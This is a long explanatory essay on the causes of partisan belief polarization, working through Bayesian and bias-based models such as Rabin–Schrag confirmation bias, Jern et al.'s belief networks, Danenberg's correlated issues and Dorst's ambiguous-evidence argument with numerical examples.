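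Now suppose that she makes one mistake. She lets her prior influence her impression of the report, so that the report itself seems to point 4.5 to 1 against the claim. Those are the correct final odds, but she mistakes them for the strength of the evidence and combines them with her prior again. Her odds become 9 × 4.5, or 40.5 to 1 against, which is more than four times her prior odds, when the report should have halved them.

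If the odds against a claim are O and the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of L, the correct new odds are O/L. Someone who counts the prior twice gets O²/L, which is higher than O whenever O is greater than L. A second report like the first would take the woman from 40.5 to about 820 to 1 against. If the first report had had a likelihood ratio of 20, her odds would have fallen from 9 to about 4, so strong evidence can still make her less doubtful.

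This formula is only an illustration, since the theory's proponents say the brain's method is a little off without specifying how. A much smaller error would also produce a trap, though for fewer people. If only a quarter of the prior leaks into the impression of the evidence, the new odds are O^1.25/L. The woman at 9 to 1 would then move in the right direction, to about 7.8 to 1. Someone more than 16 to 1 against, or about 94% sure, would still move the wrong way.

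People might count a prior twice because they remember their conclusion but forget how uncertain it was. The phobic patient concludes that a dog was probably dangerous, remembers it as dangerous, and later counts it as one more dangerous dog. In *First Impressions Matter* (1999), the economists Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. She can reasonably give a student she knows to be good the benefit of the doubt, but she makes a mistake if she then treats the higher mark as new evidence that the student is good.

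Two people who make this mistake can come to disagree more after reading the same reports. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, built a model in which some signals clearly favour one of two hypotheses and others are ambiguous. People read each ambiguous signal as supporting whichever hypothesis they currently think more likely, and remember only that reading. In their example, one person starts 75% sure of the true hypothesis and another 25% sure. Of the first eight signals, three clearly favour the truth, one clearly opposes it, three are ambiguous and one is blank. The first person ends up 99% sure of the truth and the second 14% sure. If both had ignored the ambiguous signals, which carry no information in this model, they would have ended up 92% and 57% sure.

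People do seem to make this kind of error. In *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton gave people a problem in which an effect had two possible causes, one of which had produced it more often in the past. People appeared to use that history to decide which cause was responsible this time, and then to update the history with their own decision. The problem had nothing to do with politics, so the result is evidence for the mechanism but not for its role in the partisan divide.

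### How much misreading is enough

Rabin and Schrag calculated how strong confirmation bias has to be before learning fails. In their model, a person starts with no opinion on which of two hypotheses is true and receives an endless series of signals. Each signal points to the truth with probability θ, which is greater than one half. Once the person leans towards one hypothesis, he reads every signal that supports it correctly but misreads each contrary signal as supportive with probability q. He is unaware of his misreadings and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

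Suppose he has come to lean towards the false hypothesis. A signal supports his error either because it is one of the misleading ones, which has probability 1 − θ, or because it is accurate and he misreads it, which has probability qθ. If these add up to more than a half, he will seem to see more evidence for his error than against it, and on average he will grow surer of it. Rearranging the sum gives the condition:

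q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

When 60% of signals are accurate, the threshold is one sixth. The better the evidence, the more misreading it takes.

| Share of signals that are accurate | Misreading rate above which an error can sustain itself | Chance of ending up certain and wrong if q is 1/4 | Chance if q is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1/6 | 18% | 34% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 0% | 13% |
| 90% | 4/9 | 0% | 2% |

Below the threshold, the person may be wrong for a long time but will eventually discover the truth, while above it, more information can make matters worse. Economists had commonly assumed that experience corrects mistakes. In politics, a voter who hears about crime through anecdotes and slogans receives weak signals, so even a mild tendency to misread them could keep him wrong.

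The effect is larger when a person leans the wrong way before receiving any signals. Rabin and Schrag considered someone who thinks a false hypothesis is 60% likely, receives signals that are accurate 55% of the time, and misreads a third of the signals that contradict his belief. He has a nearly 80% chance of never abandoning the error.

The model also implies that someone who has recently switched sides is probably not confident enough in the new view. He used to misread evidence in its favour, so he must have seen a good deal of it to be persuaded. The bias makes most people overconfident, though, because they have usually spent more time on their current side than on the other.

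Rabin and Schrag admit that their assumptions are crude. Their model assigns the same misreading rate to a person who is 51% sure as to one who is 99% sure, though one would expect the rate to rise with confidence. Fryer and colleagues add that the model does not explain why people misread signals. They suggest that people misread them because memory is limited and storing an interpretation takes less effort than storing the ambiguous signal.

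### One tendency behind many biases

Some psychologists have tried to reduce many known biases to one. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, propose that 17 of them each arise from a basic belief combined with a general tendency to process information in ways that fit it. They list six basic beliefs, among them "I make correct assessments" and "My group is good". People who believe that their own assessments are correct will tend to conclude that anyone who disagrees is biased. This would explain why people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, and why supporters of opposing sides can each think the same news report is hostile to them. People who believe that their group is good will tend to blame its misdeeds on circumstances.

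Oeberst and Imhoff argue that none of this requires a motive. People who are usually right about where their keys are and what happens when they jump may generalise from experience to the belief that they judge things correctly. People also look for confirming evidence when they have no stake in the answer. In an experiment by the psychologists Mark Snyder and William Swann, participants who had to find out whether a stranger was introverted or extraverted searched mainly for evidence of whichever trait the researchers had named.

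If the proposal is right, biases that rest on the same basic belief should tend to occur in the same people, and asking people to consider the opposite of that belief should reduce all of them. So far there is only modest evidence of a common tendency. Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle (2024), in *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias*, gave 200 people nine tasks that measured how one-sidedly they searched for evidence, weighed it and remembered it. People who searched one-sidedly in one type of experiment tended to do so in the others, and the same was true of weighing and remembering. Links between the three, such as between searching and remembering, were weaker, which suggests that confirmation bias is real but may be several habits.

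Oeberst and Imhoff contrast their theory with Bayesian updating, in which they say a given piece of information means the same thing to everyone. That is too strong, because people who distrust a source can properly assign its report a different likelihood ratio. Some of the behaviour they list, such as discounting a report because of who published it, could therefore be either bias or sensible caution.

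The main rival to this proposal is coherence-based reasoning. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) describe the mind as a network that links facts, beliefs, feelings and possible conclusions. Each element strengthens those it fits with and weakens those it conflicts with, until the network settles with most of its parts in agreement. The evidence affects the conclusion, but an emerging conclusion also changes how the evidence looks.

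They illustrate this with a study in which the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked a journal's referees to review an article. Referees whose views the results supported mostly recommended acceptance with moderate revisions, while most of the others wanted rejection or major changes. Their judgments of the article's methods followed the same pattern, although those judgments are supposed to be a reason for the recommendation, not a result of it. Simon and Read regard this as a side effect of a useful process, since people need some way of fitting conflicting cues together to reach any conclusion. The process goes wrong when something irrelevant or too powerful, which they call an attractor, makes everything else fit with it. A strong prior belief, a wish, a mood or a political party can be an attractor.

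Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-consistent information processing or coherence-based reasoning*, suggest that belief-consistent processing is a special case of coherence-based reasoning, one in which influence runs only from the belief to the evidence. They expect this when the prior belief is strong, or when a weak one meets no opposition. In other cases the evidence should change the belief as well. They note that most studies measure only how people treat evidence or only how their beliefs change. This matters for politics because a partisan who judges an unwelcome study harshly may still have moved a little towards its conclusion.

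### Motivated reasoning and the protection of identity

In the theories above, a belief alone is enough to distort how people treat evidence, whereas motivated reasoning also involves a wish. The psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished between reasoning to reach an accurate conclusion and reasoning to reach a particular one. In experiments that Simon and Read cite, people who received an unfavourable medical result doubted the validity of the test and played down the seriousness of the condition.

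Theories based on prior belief and theories based on motive make different predictions when people believe something they do not want to be true. A man who is convinced that he is ill, and dreads it, will read an ambiguous test result as bad news if his belief governs his reading and as good news if his wishes do. A phobia is hard to explain as motivated reasoning, because nobody wants to be surrounded by dangerous dogs, but self-serving beliefs about taxes are hard to explain without a motive. In politics, people's beliefs and desires usually agree. A Republican who expected crime to rise under Joe Biden could also use the rise as an argument against him, so either theory can explain why he tells a pollster that crime rose.

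Researchers have evidence both for and against the idea that bias needs a motive. Oeberst and Imhoff note that people's self-esteem does not seem to rise after they favour their own group, as it should if they did so to feel good about themselves. By contrast, Simon and Read describe experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to argue one side of a case. The participants came to believe in their side and wanted it to win, and payments of up to €100 for unbiased judgments did not remove the effect.

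The legal scholar Dan Kahan proposed a more specifically political motive, which he calls identity-protective cognition. An ordinary person's opinion about gun control or global warming has almost no effect on crime or the climate, so being wrong does that person very little harm, while disagreeing with friends, relatives and colleagues may do a great deal. Holding the group's view can therefore be sensible for each individual, even if the country suffers when everyone does so.

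This theory holds that people use their reasoning to protect their standing, so it predicts that better reasoners will be better at defending their group's view. If partisan error came from carelessness or poor reasoning, better reasoners should be less partisan. In *The Partisan Brain*, Van Bavel and Pereira describe a study in which people interpreted a table of figures. When the subject was not political, people with strong mathematical skills did well. When the table compared crime in cities that had and had not banned handguns, skilled liberals did well if the right answer was that the ban reduced crime, and skilled conservatives did well if it was the opposite.

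The result fits Kahan's theory but does not prove it. A skilled liberal who already has good reasons to think that gun control works may check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, without thinking about her friends' views. To separate the effects of identity and prior belief, researchers would need to study people who privately expect the opposite of what their group believes.

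Van Bavel and Pereira generalise the idea. In their model, people want to be accurate but also to belong, to have status and to feel morally right, and a party can satisfy several of these wants. When these other goals together outweigh accuracy, belief shifts towards the party. They think this affects memory and perhaps perception as well as reasoning. In one study, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to falsely remember George W. Bush being on holiday during Hurricane Katrina, and Republicans were more likely to falsely remember Barack Obama shaking hands with Iran's president.

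They also describe a rival interpretation, in which people use their party's position as a shortcut. A voter with no time to study a welfare bill may reasonably assume that a party she usually agrees with has judged it well. She ends up with the same opinion as someone protecting an identity, but she would drop it if she learned the party had made a mistake.

### What a general bias cannot supply

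All these theories can explain why beliefs last, but they are less able to explain who believes what. In Rabin and Schrag's model, if 60% of signals are accurate and people misread half of those that contradict their current belief, 34% of people become certain of the false hypothesis. Who does so depends on the luck of their early signals. If Republicans and Democrats start with no opinion and receive the same kind of signals, about 34% of each party will be wrong, so people will disagree persistently but not along party lines.

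The errors would not cluster either, because bad luck with the early evidence on crime does not make bad luck with the evidence on vaccines more likely.

Laboratory research supports the same conclusion. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, measured several biases in how people update probabilities and found that people differ widely in which ones they have. Most of the biases averaged out across the population. Such a bias can still harden individual opinions, but it will open a gap between two camps only if something pushes members of the same camp in the same direction.

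In experiments on confirmation bias, the researchers provide that push. Rabin and Schrag describe one in which the psychologists John Darley and Paget Gross asked 70 students to judge a nine-year-old girl's abilities. Some students learned that she came from a prosperous family and others that she came from a poor one. Students who knew only this put her reading at grade level 4.29 if they thought she was prosperous and 3.90 if they thought she was poor, a gap of 0.39. The other students also watched a video, the same for all of them, in which she answered test questions with mixed success. They put her at 4.67 and 3.71, a gap of 0.96.

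The study was small, but it separates the effect of the students' bias from the effect of the belief they started with, which is hard to do in politics. The students' way of interpreting the video more than doubled the gap, but the gap began with what the researchers had told them. If Darley and Gross had swapped the descriptions, the same students with the same bias would presumably have drawn the opposite conclusions. Similarly, chance decided which opinion the participants who argued a randomly assigned side came to defend. Oeberst and colleagues describe an even odder case, in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had given the opposite of their real answers to political questions, and the participants went on to explain and justify opinions they had never held.

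The theorists partly acknowledge this. Simon and Read say that their framework covers how people combine the material in front of them, not where that material comes from. Oeberst and Imhoff's basic beliefs have a similar limit. Democrats and Republicans both believe that their own group is good, but that belief contains nothing about crime, vaccines or the planet's temperature.

Beliefs that switch between parties are another problem for these theories. If Republicans had a trapped prior that crime was rising, it should have survived Trump's return to office, but by 2026 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think crime was rising. Trust in elections has reversed too, over a longer period. Simon and Read note that 95% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans trusted the result of the 2020 presidential election, whereas Democrats distrusted Bush's victory in 2004. In both elections,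 the losing side distrusted the result. The same tendency may well have been at work both times, but only the election result explains which party was distrustful.

A defender of the general-bias theory can plausibly reply that the trapped prior may be about the parties rather than about crime or elections. If people start out believing that their own side is honest and competent and the other side is not, that belief can affect how they interpret almost any political news. They will expect crime to rise when the other party governs and fall when their own does, which accounts for the reversal. Their views on crime and vaccines will go together because both depend on the same loyalty. Simon and Read make a similar proposal, describing party identification as an attractor. Because millions of people share a party, they would also share the starting belief.

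Rabin and Schrag's model suggests that the starting belief would not have to be strong. Suppose the members of one party begin by thinking a false claim 60% likely, while members of the other think it 40% likely. As before, 60% of signals are accurate and people misread half of the signals that contradict their beliefs. In the first party, 72% will end up certain that the claim is true, compared with only about 8% in the second. A 20-point difference in how probable the claim seemed has become a difference of more than 60 points in the share of people who are sure of it. If nobody misread anything, both parties would eventually reject the claim.

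So in this model the bias is necessary for a lasting gap and explains most of the gap's size. But even on this reply the bias is not sufficient, because the 20-point difference must have another source. People's families, neighbours, religion, work and values influence which party they join, and these differ between the camps for reasons unrelated to a reasoning flaw that both camps share.

Party loyalty also does not tell people what to believe about a particular subject unless someone informs them what their side thinks. Van Bavel and Pereira describe experiments on support for a welfare policy. When participants did not know which party backed it, liberals preferred a generous version and conservatives a strict one. When they did know, they preferred whatever their party backed, even if it went against their ideology. The policy was a matter of preference, not fact, but the experiments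 show how much can depend on an outside cue. Anyone who explains the divide by identity therefore also has to include party leaders, the news that carries their message and people's willingness to trust it, which are the causes that the rival theories propose.

Finally, a bias in favour of one's party should affect every subject on which a party could have an opinion, yet the two parties barely differ on many factual questions. Something else has to turn a question into a test of loyalty. This happened with COVID-19 in the United States but much less in Britain, although British voters presumably have the same cognitive biases.

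## Models in which careful reasoners still drift apart

Careful reasoners can be expected to converge only under certain conditions. Many theorists added biases to their models because they expected convergence. Others have modeled what happens when one of the conditions fails, and in their models people who make no mistakes can move further apart after seeing the same evidence.

### When shared evidence brings people together

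The mathematician Joseph Doob proved the best-known convergence result in 1949. As Danenberg summarises it, someone who applies Bayes' rule to an endless series of independent observations will become certain of the truth if she gave it some chance at the start and no other possibility would produce exactly the same pattern of observations. When both conditions hold for two people, they will therefore agree in the end, however far apart they began. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people agree about which events are possible, their predictions of future observations will become almost identical as their shared evidence accumulates.

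Neither theorem guarantees agreement after a few reports, and both allow permanent disagreement. Doob's theorem does not apply if two accounts of the world would produce the same evidence, and the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins covers only what people expect to observe. Two voters could make identical forecasts of next year's crime figures and disagree forever about whether policing or an ageing population explains them.

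Suppose the possible answers to a question lie along a line, such as "crime fell", "crime stayed the same" and "crime rose", and an optimist and a pessimist agree on how probable a piece of evidence would be under each answer. In 2013 the economists Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved that this evidence cannot shift the optimist's beliefs towards "fell" all along the line while shifting the pessimist's towards "rose". The optimist's shift would make "fell" more probable to her and "rose" less probable, so the evidence would have to fit "fell" better than "rose". The pessimist's shift would require the opposite.

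The result is narrower than it sounds, because it concerns the whole set of a person's beliefs and not their average. Suppose the optimist puts 50% on a 10% fall in crime, 40% on no change and 10% on a 10% rise. Her average estimate is a 4% fall. A reliable report then rules out "no change" but gives no other information. She now puts 83% on the fall and 17% on the rise, so her average estimate becomes a 6.7% fall. A pessimist with the opposite beliefs moves from a 4% rise to a 6.7% rise. The theorem still holds, because the optimist has also become readier to believe that crime rose. But a survey that recorded only each person's average estimate would find belief polarization.

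### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

Most political claims are tied to other beliefs, which makes divergence much easier. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is. They judge the board in the same way but disagree about a background fact.

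The three psychologists represent such situations as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which facts affect the probability of which others. One of their networks concerns a well-known 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. In the network, a study's result depends both on whether the death penalty really deters and on what most experts believe, since researchers may tend to find what they expect. Alice and Bob agree on these chances that a study will find a deterrent effect:

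| | Most experts believe it deters | Most experts believe it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It does deter | 90% | 50% |
| It does not deter | 50% | 10% |

Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. Bob is 80% sure that it does not, and also thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with him. They then read one study that finds deterrence and one that does not.

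If the experts are right, the chance of getting those two results is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If they are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The conflict between the studies is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, and Alice and Bob both raise their probability that this is so from 68% to 86%. Alice thinks that if the experts are wrong, it is probably because the death penalty deters and they deny it, so her belief in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%. Bob thinks that if they are wrong, it is probably because the death penalty does not deter and they claim it does, so his belief in deterrence falls from 20% to 12%.

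Jern and colleagues also worked out which networks allow this. If background beliefs can affect the evidence only through the disputed claim, two people who agree on the network must move in the same direction. If background beliefs can also affect the evidence in another way, as they do here through expert opinion, the two people can move in opposite directions. This complicates the common view that mixed evidence ought to bring opponents closer together. To meet in the middle, one must become surer of the claim and the other less sure, which the first kind of network also rules out. Any network that allows reasonable people to converge in this way also allows them to diverge if they start from different background beliefs.

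Divergence does not require carefully chosen numbers. *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) describes it as relatively common in simulations. When the same psychologists later filled in the networks with random probabilities, 5% to 12% of the trials produced divergence, depending on the network and on how they drew the probabilities. Divergence was still the exception, and because the probabilities were random, the trials don't measure how often partisans hold the background beliefs that would cause it.

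A single piece of evidence can push careful reasoners apart if their background beliefs differ. In a 1991 experiment, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and each group became surer of its own view. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns even at a safe plant and been reassured by the containment, while the opponents may have thought that a safe plant would have no breakdowns. In politics, the most important background belief is often how far to trust the source, and researchers have separate models for that.

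### Learning that two issues go together

In the networks above, people diverge about one claim because they disagree about something else. Danenberg shows that two people can diverge on every issue at once. His example has two issues, the economy and immigration. On each, either the liberal or the conservative policy is right, and two people are unsure which. The first leans liberal on both issues and the second leans conservative on both. They then learn that the same side is right on both issues, but not which side.

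| What is right | Liberal-leaning agent, before | After | Conservative-leaning agent, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal on the economy only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Liberal on immigration only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| **Liberal on the economy, in total** | **5/8** | **3/4** | **3/8** | **1/4** |

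The news rules out the two mixed cases, which had made up half of each agent's probability, and doubles the probability of the other two. The liberal-leaning agent still thinks "liberal on both" is three times as probable as "conservative on both". But the mixed cases had kept her closer to 50% on each issue. Without them, her belief that the liberal economic policy is right rises from 62.5% to 75%, while the other agent's falls from 37.5% to 25%. The same happens on immigration, so the gap between the agents doubles from 25 to 50 percentage points on each issue.

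More evidence of the same kind will never end the disagreement, because a world in which liberals are right about everything and a world in which conservatives are right about everything would both produce evidence that the issues go together. Doob's second condition therefore fails. Danenberg also proves that, when there are two issues with two positions each, evidence that the issues go together is essentially the only public evidence that can permanently drive people apart on both. With more positions, other kinds of evidence can do it too, but they must all leave both extremes possible on each issue and not favour one side overall. Danenberg compares such evidence to balanced news coverage, and cites historians' account of how the tobacco industry used broadcasters' duty of balance to prolong the controversy over smoking.

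In Danenberg's example, beliefs cluster and diverge for the same reason, and neither requires a bias. Theories of general bias explain the clustering poorly. The weak point of his example is that the agents learn that the right answers go together, whereas voters mostly see that politicians' positions go together. A party may combine low taxes with strict immigration control because of its coalition's history, which is no reason to think that the two policies are right or wrong together. Danenberg suggests that people come to see mixed positions as inconsistent when they learn how an ideology fits together, and notes that consistent positions are more common among the politically sophisticated. He does not try to explain where the alignment comes from. If voters learn it from party leaders, his model depends on elite cues.

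The effect is also limited in size. If both agents were already 90% sure that the issues went together, learning it for certain would widen the gap between them by only 5 points. The agents diverge widely only when they learn something they thought fairly unlikely.

Danenberg then asks how much further apart two Bayesians could move. In the table, both agents raised their probability of "conservative on both", from 1/8 to 1/4 and from 3/8 to 3/4. They diverged on each issue taken separately but moved in parallel on the combination. His theorems show that this is no accident. For two issues with two positions each, they come to this:

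| The agents move apart on | After one piece of evidence | Permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Each issue separately | Possible | Possible |
| Each issue, and "conservative on both" | Possible | Impossible |
| Each issue, "conservative on both", and "conservative on at least one" | Impossible | Impossible |

The disagreement in the middle row is temporary. Suppose a report could not appear if each side were right on one issue, and is twice as probable if liberals are right on both issues as if conservatives are. A committed liberal who thought there was a 2% chance that conservatives were right on both will lower it to about 1%. Now take a conservative who put that chance at 58%, the chance that liberals were right on both at 2%, and the chance of a split at 40%. He will raise his 58% to 94%, because the report rules out a split. But each further report of this kind halves the odds in favour of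 conservatives being right on both, and after five reports in all he will think it more probable that liberals are.

The last row offers a possible test. If the same evidence made liberals more confident that liberals are right about everything and less confident that conservatives are, and had the opposite effect on conservatives, Bayes' rule could not explain it. Pollsters rarely collect the data for this test because they ask about one issue at a time.

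### The rule against foreseeing a change of mind

The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, argues that models like these miss the most puzzling feature of polarization, which is that people can predict it. A student who moves to a liberal university in a liberal city can guess which way her opinions will shift. Dorst cites a study in which 30% of students became more liberal at college and 17% became more conservative.

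Someone who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect new evidence to move her belief in a particular direction on average. Suppose she thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 70% of the time. Heads would lower her probability that the coin is fair to about 42%, and tails would raise it to 62.5%. Heads has a 60% chance, so the weighted average of the two later beliefs is 50%, where she started. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Intuitively, if she had good reason to think that better information would make her surer of something, she should be surer of it already.

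Danenberg's agents obey the rule. Before the news, the liberal-leaning agent is at 62.5% on each issue and gives an even chance that the issues go together. Learning that they do would raise her to 75% on each issue, and learning that they do not would lower her to 50%. These average to 62.5%, so she could not have predicted that she would become more liberal. The model does not describe people who could have predicted their own shift.

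It is hard to prove that any real person breaks the rule, because a student might be unsure which way college will shift her views. Dorst avoids this problem by considering two claims together. Nathan has no political opinions but is about to form some. He gives a 50% chance that abortion is wrong and a 50% chance that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the claims, so he gives a 50% chance that they are both true or both false. He also knows that nearly everyone who follows politics accepts both claims or rejects both. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that he will become a Republican who is at least 70% sure that both are true, and a 40% chance that he will become a Democrat who is at least 70% sure that both are false. Then he can expect his future confidence that the claims are both true or both false to average at least 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. His confidence now is 50%,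 so he is breaking the rule.

A natural objection is that Nathan should not treat the claims as unconnected, since if Republicans are right about abortion, they may be more likely to be right about guns. Dorst replies with a general proof that needs two premises: Nathan expects his future opinions on the two claims to go together, and he does not expect to end up thinking the claims themselves are less closely connected than he does now.

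The second premise is less secure than Dorst suggests, because becoming confident weakens the connection between claims in the sense that the proof uses. Suppose Nathan begins 80% sure that the claims stand or fall together, with 40% on both being true and 40% on both being false. He has an even chance of becoming a Republican who puts 70% on both being true or a Democrat who puts 70% on both being false, with 10% on each other combination in either case. His average future belief then matches his present one, so he breaks no rule of Bayesian updating. But this works only if he already believes, before he has any political opinions, that one party is probably right about both subjects. Few undecided people probably think that way. If Dorst's argument is right, then, either newcomers to politics already see the parties' views as packages that are true or false as a whole, or they do not update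 as standard Bayesians.

### Ambiguous evidence

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that the rule fails for a reasonable person when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that she ought to be unsure how to respond to it. He does not conclude that partisans are irrational.

His main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make an English word. The string has a solution if a coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. If she sees "planet", she knows there is a solution. If she finds nothing, she may have missed an obvious word, and she cannot tell how much her failure should count against a solution.

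Suppose Haley finds the word half the time when there is one. A standard Bayesian who found nothing would lower her confidence that there is a word from one-half to one-third. Since she finds a word a quarter of the time overall, her average confidence would be ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓, or 50%, as the rule requires. Dorst proposes that Haley is also partly sensitive to whether a string looks like a word, although she cannot always tell that it does. When she finds nothing, she ought to be two-thirds confident if she has missed a word and one-third confident if there is none. Her average confidence is then ½ × ⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ + ¼ × 1, or about 58%.

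Haley can thus expect to become more confident of heads, even though her beliefs are always at least as accurate as the standard Bayesian's and sometimes more accurate. Dorst thinks this makes her beliefs rational. He counts a change of belief as rational if a person could expect it to improve her accuracy and her decisions, and he proves that such changes can break the martingale rule only when the evidence is ambiguous.

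A standard Bayesian will object that Haley could check her own confidence and, if it is two-thirds, infer that there must be a word. Dorst answers that she may know how confident she is without knowing how confident she ought to be, since people are sometimes confident for bad reasons. The success of his theory depends largely on this answer, because the theory fails if a reasonable person can always work out what her evidence supports.

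Dorst tested the idea with about 230 people. Some, like Haley, saw a solvable puzzle when a coin landed heads, and others saw one when it landed tails. On average, the first group ended up 57.7% confident of heads and the second 36.3%, although everyone should have started at 50%. To check whether people were simply underreacting to weak evidence, Dorst showed other participants marbles from an urn. One colour proved which way the coin had landed, and the other was weak evidence whose strength anyone could calculate. These participants moved apart much less.

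The experiment shows that searching for something can push two groups in opposite directions, and that ambiguity strengthens this effect. It does not show that the participants were rational. They may have made the simple error of not treating an unsuccessful search as a sign that there was nothing to find, which would produce the same averages.

### Unequal scrutiny

One puzzle moves Haley's confidence in heads from 50% to 58%. If her confidence averages 58% across a hundred tosses, she will typically be about 97% sure that more than half of the coins landed heads, up from about 50% at the start. Someone whose puzzles were solvable on tails would become just as sure of the opposite. This requires Haley to forget each string and remember only how confident it left her. Fryer and colleagues' model also relies on people storing an interpretation and discarding the evidence, but they treated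 this as a flaw. Dorst argues that the forgetting is reasonable because it does not change her opinion about any coin, although he admits that it prevents her from meeting the strictest standard of rationality.

Dorst thinks political arguments work like the word puzzles. Researchers have found that people spend more time looking for flaws in studies they disagree with than in studies they agree with. A reader who finds a flaw knows what to think of the study, but a reader who finds none may have missed one. In one of his examples, a reader who is 25% sure that guns increase safety examines a study that supports the claim. She will be 20% sure if she finds a flaw, 23% sure if there is a flaw that she misses, and 27% sure if the study is sound. On average she can expect to end up at about 24%. The shift is tiny, but people read many studies, so such shifts can add up.

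She also has a reason to examine this study rather than one that supports her view. People are better at finding faults in arguments they already know how to answer, so she can expect to learn more from examining it. In Dorst's simulations, two groups began at 50% confidence and always examined whichever study they expected to make them more accurate. The groups were better at spotting flaws on opposite sides, and their opinions moved steadily apart. Each choice was sensible when they made it, although they would have been more accurate if they had examined both sides equally.

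An earlier essay in Phenomenal World uses the same reasoning to argue that polarization resembles overfishing more than a bad diet. People who eat badly would be better off if they changed their habits, so education may help them. Someone who fishes less than his neighbours only loses his catch. If partisans are like the fishermen, teaching them to reason better will do little, and a remedy would have to change the choices they face.

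The economist Federico Vaccari derives unequal scrutiny from a simpler assumption, that careful reading takes effort. In the main example of his *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024), two people bet on whether A or B is true. One is 70% sure of A and the other 30% sure. Both receive a report whose headline is right 60% of the time and whose details are right 80% of the time. Reading the headline takes no effort, while reading the details takes effort equivalent to a tenth of the value of a correct bet. In the example, the headline supports A and the details support B.

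After reading the headline, the person who favours A is 78% sure of it. Reading the details would make her right only slightly more often, so she stops there. The headline leaves the other person 39% sure of A, which is uncertain enough to make the details worth reading, and they lower that figure to 14%. The gap between the two, which was 40 points before the headline, is now 64. If the first person had read the details, her confidence would have fallen to 47%. An observer who assumed that both had read everything would accuse the first person of confirmation bias.

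People in Vaccari's model can diverge without ambiguity or forgetfulness. Because they obey the martingale rule, the model explains why people sometimes diverge but not why they can foresee it. It also makes general flaws in reasoning harder to separate from differences in information, because two people who receive the same report may take in different parts of it.

### Whether people reason like the models

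The most direct test of these models concerns medicine, not politics. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues with 314 Americans. Participants read about a patient who had one of four diseases, which fell into two types, and saw how common each disease was. They then saw two conflicting test results. For some participants, these results should have strengthened their original diagnosis, raising an ideal reasoner's confidence from 65% to 83%.

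About 45% of these participants became surer, compared with 31% of a control group whose test results should have changed nothing. But they became surer by so little that, on average, they did not differ detectably from the control group. Test results that should have reduced people's confidence clearly did. In the model that best fitted people's answers, a reasoner can keep only about two possibilities in mind at once. Gelpí and colleagues conclude that limited attention may sometimes make people polarize less than they should.

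A second experiment, with 1,206 people, switched to topics such as acid lakes. Some participants were told that one of the possible causes would mean higher taxes for them, but this had no detectable effect on how people responded to the evidence. Political differences did appear in the priors. Before seeing any tests, liberals and moderates thought human activity was a more likely cause of acidification than natural causes, and conservatives did not.

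So people can diverge for the reasons that the Bayesian networks describe, at least weakly and when a researcher has given them the background beliefs. Researchers have not shown that this happens when a Democrat and a Republican read the same report. Jern and colleagues say that participants in the older experiments may or may not have made the assumptions behind their networks, and claim only that those experiments cannot prove irrationality. To go further, researchers would have to ask people about their background beliefs before showing them the evidence, and check whether those beliefs predict which way their opinions move.

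The models also require people to differ from the start. Alice begins at 80% and Bob at 20%, and Danenberg's agents already lean towards opposite parties. Dorst comes closest to explaining how the difference arises. People who live among libertarians hear libertarian arguments and learn to find flaws in the case for government, while people who live among liberals learn to find flaws in the case against it. If he is right, careful reasoning widens the gap, but people's social surroundings determine which side they end up on.

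Even so, the models weaken one argument for bias. The partisan gap over crime reversed between 2024 and 2026, but this could be because people believe their own party governs better, and they can apply that belief without misreading anything. It is still hard to explain why decades of crime figures under presidents of both parties have not brought the two camps' beliefs about presidents closer together. Crime has many causes, so each camp may be able to attribute the years that don't fit its view to something other than the president. People may also never have seen the figures, or may have dismissed the ones they disliked. An opinion poll would look much the same in all three cases.

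## Models and arguments about whom people trust

Hardly anyone who believes the climate is warming has measured it. Most people rely on science journalists, who rely on researchers and the institutions that certify them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), points out that even a climatologist who analyses samples from the Arctic depends on chemists, statisticians and programmers whose work she cannot check. Crime statistics pass through a similar chain, from police officers to federal statisticians to reporters.

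Two people who reason in the same way can disagree because they trust different sources. Bayes' rule specifies how their opinion of a source should affect their beliefs, but not how they should form that opinion.

### Judging a source by one's own opinions

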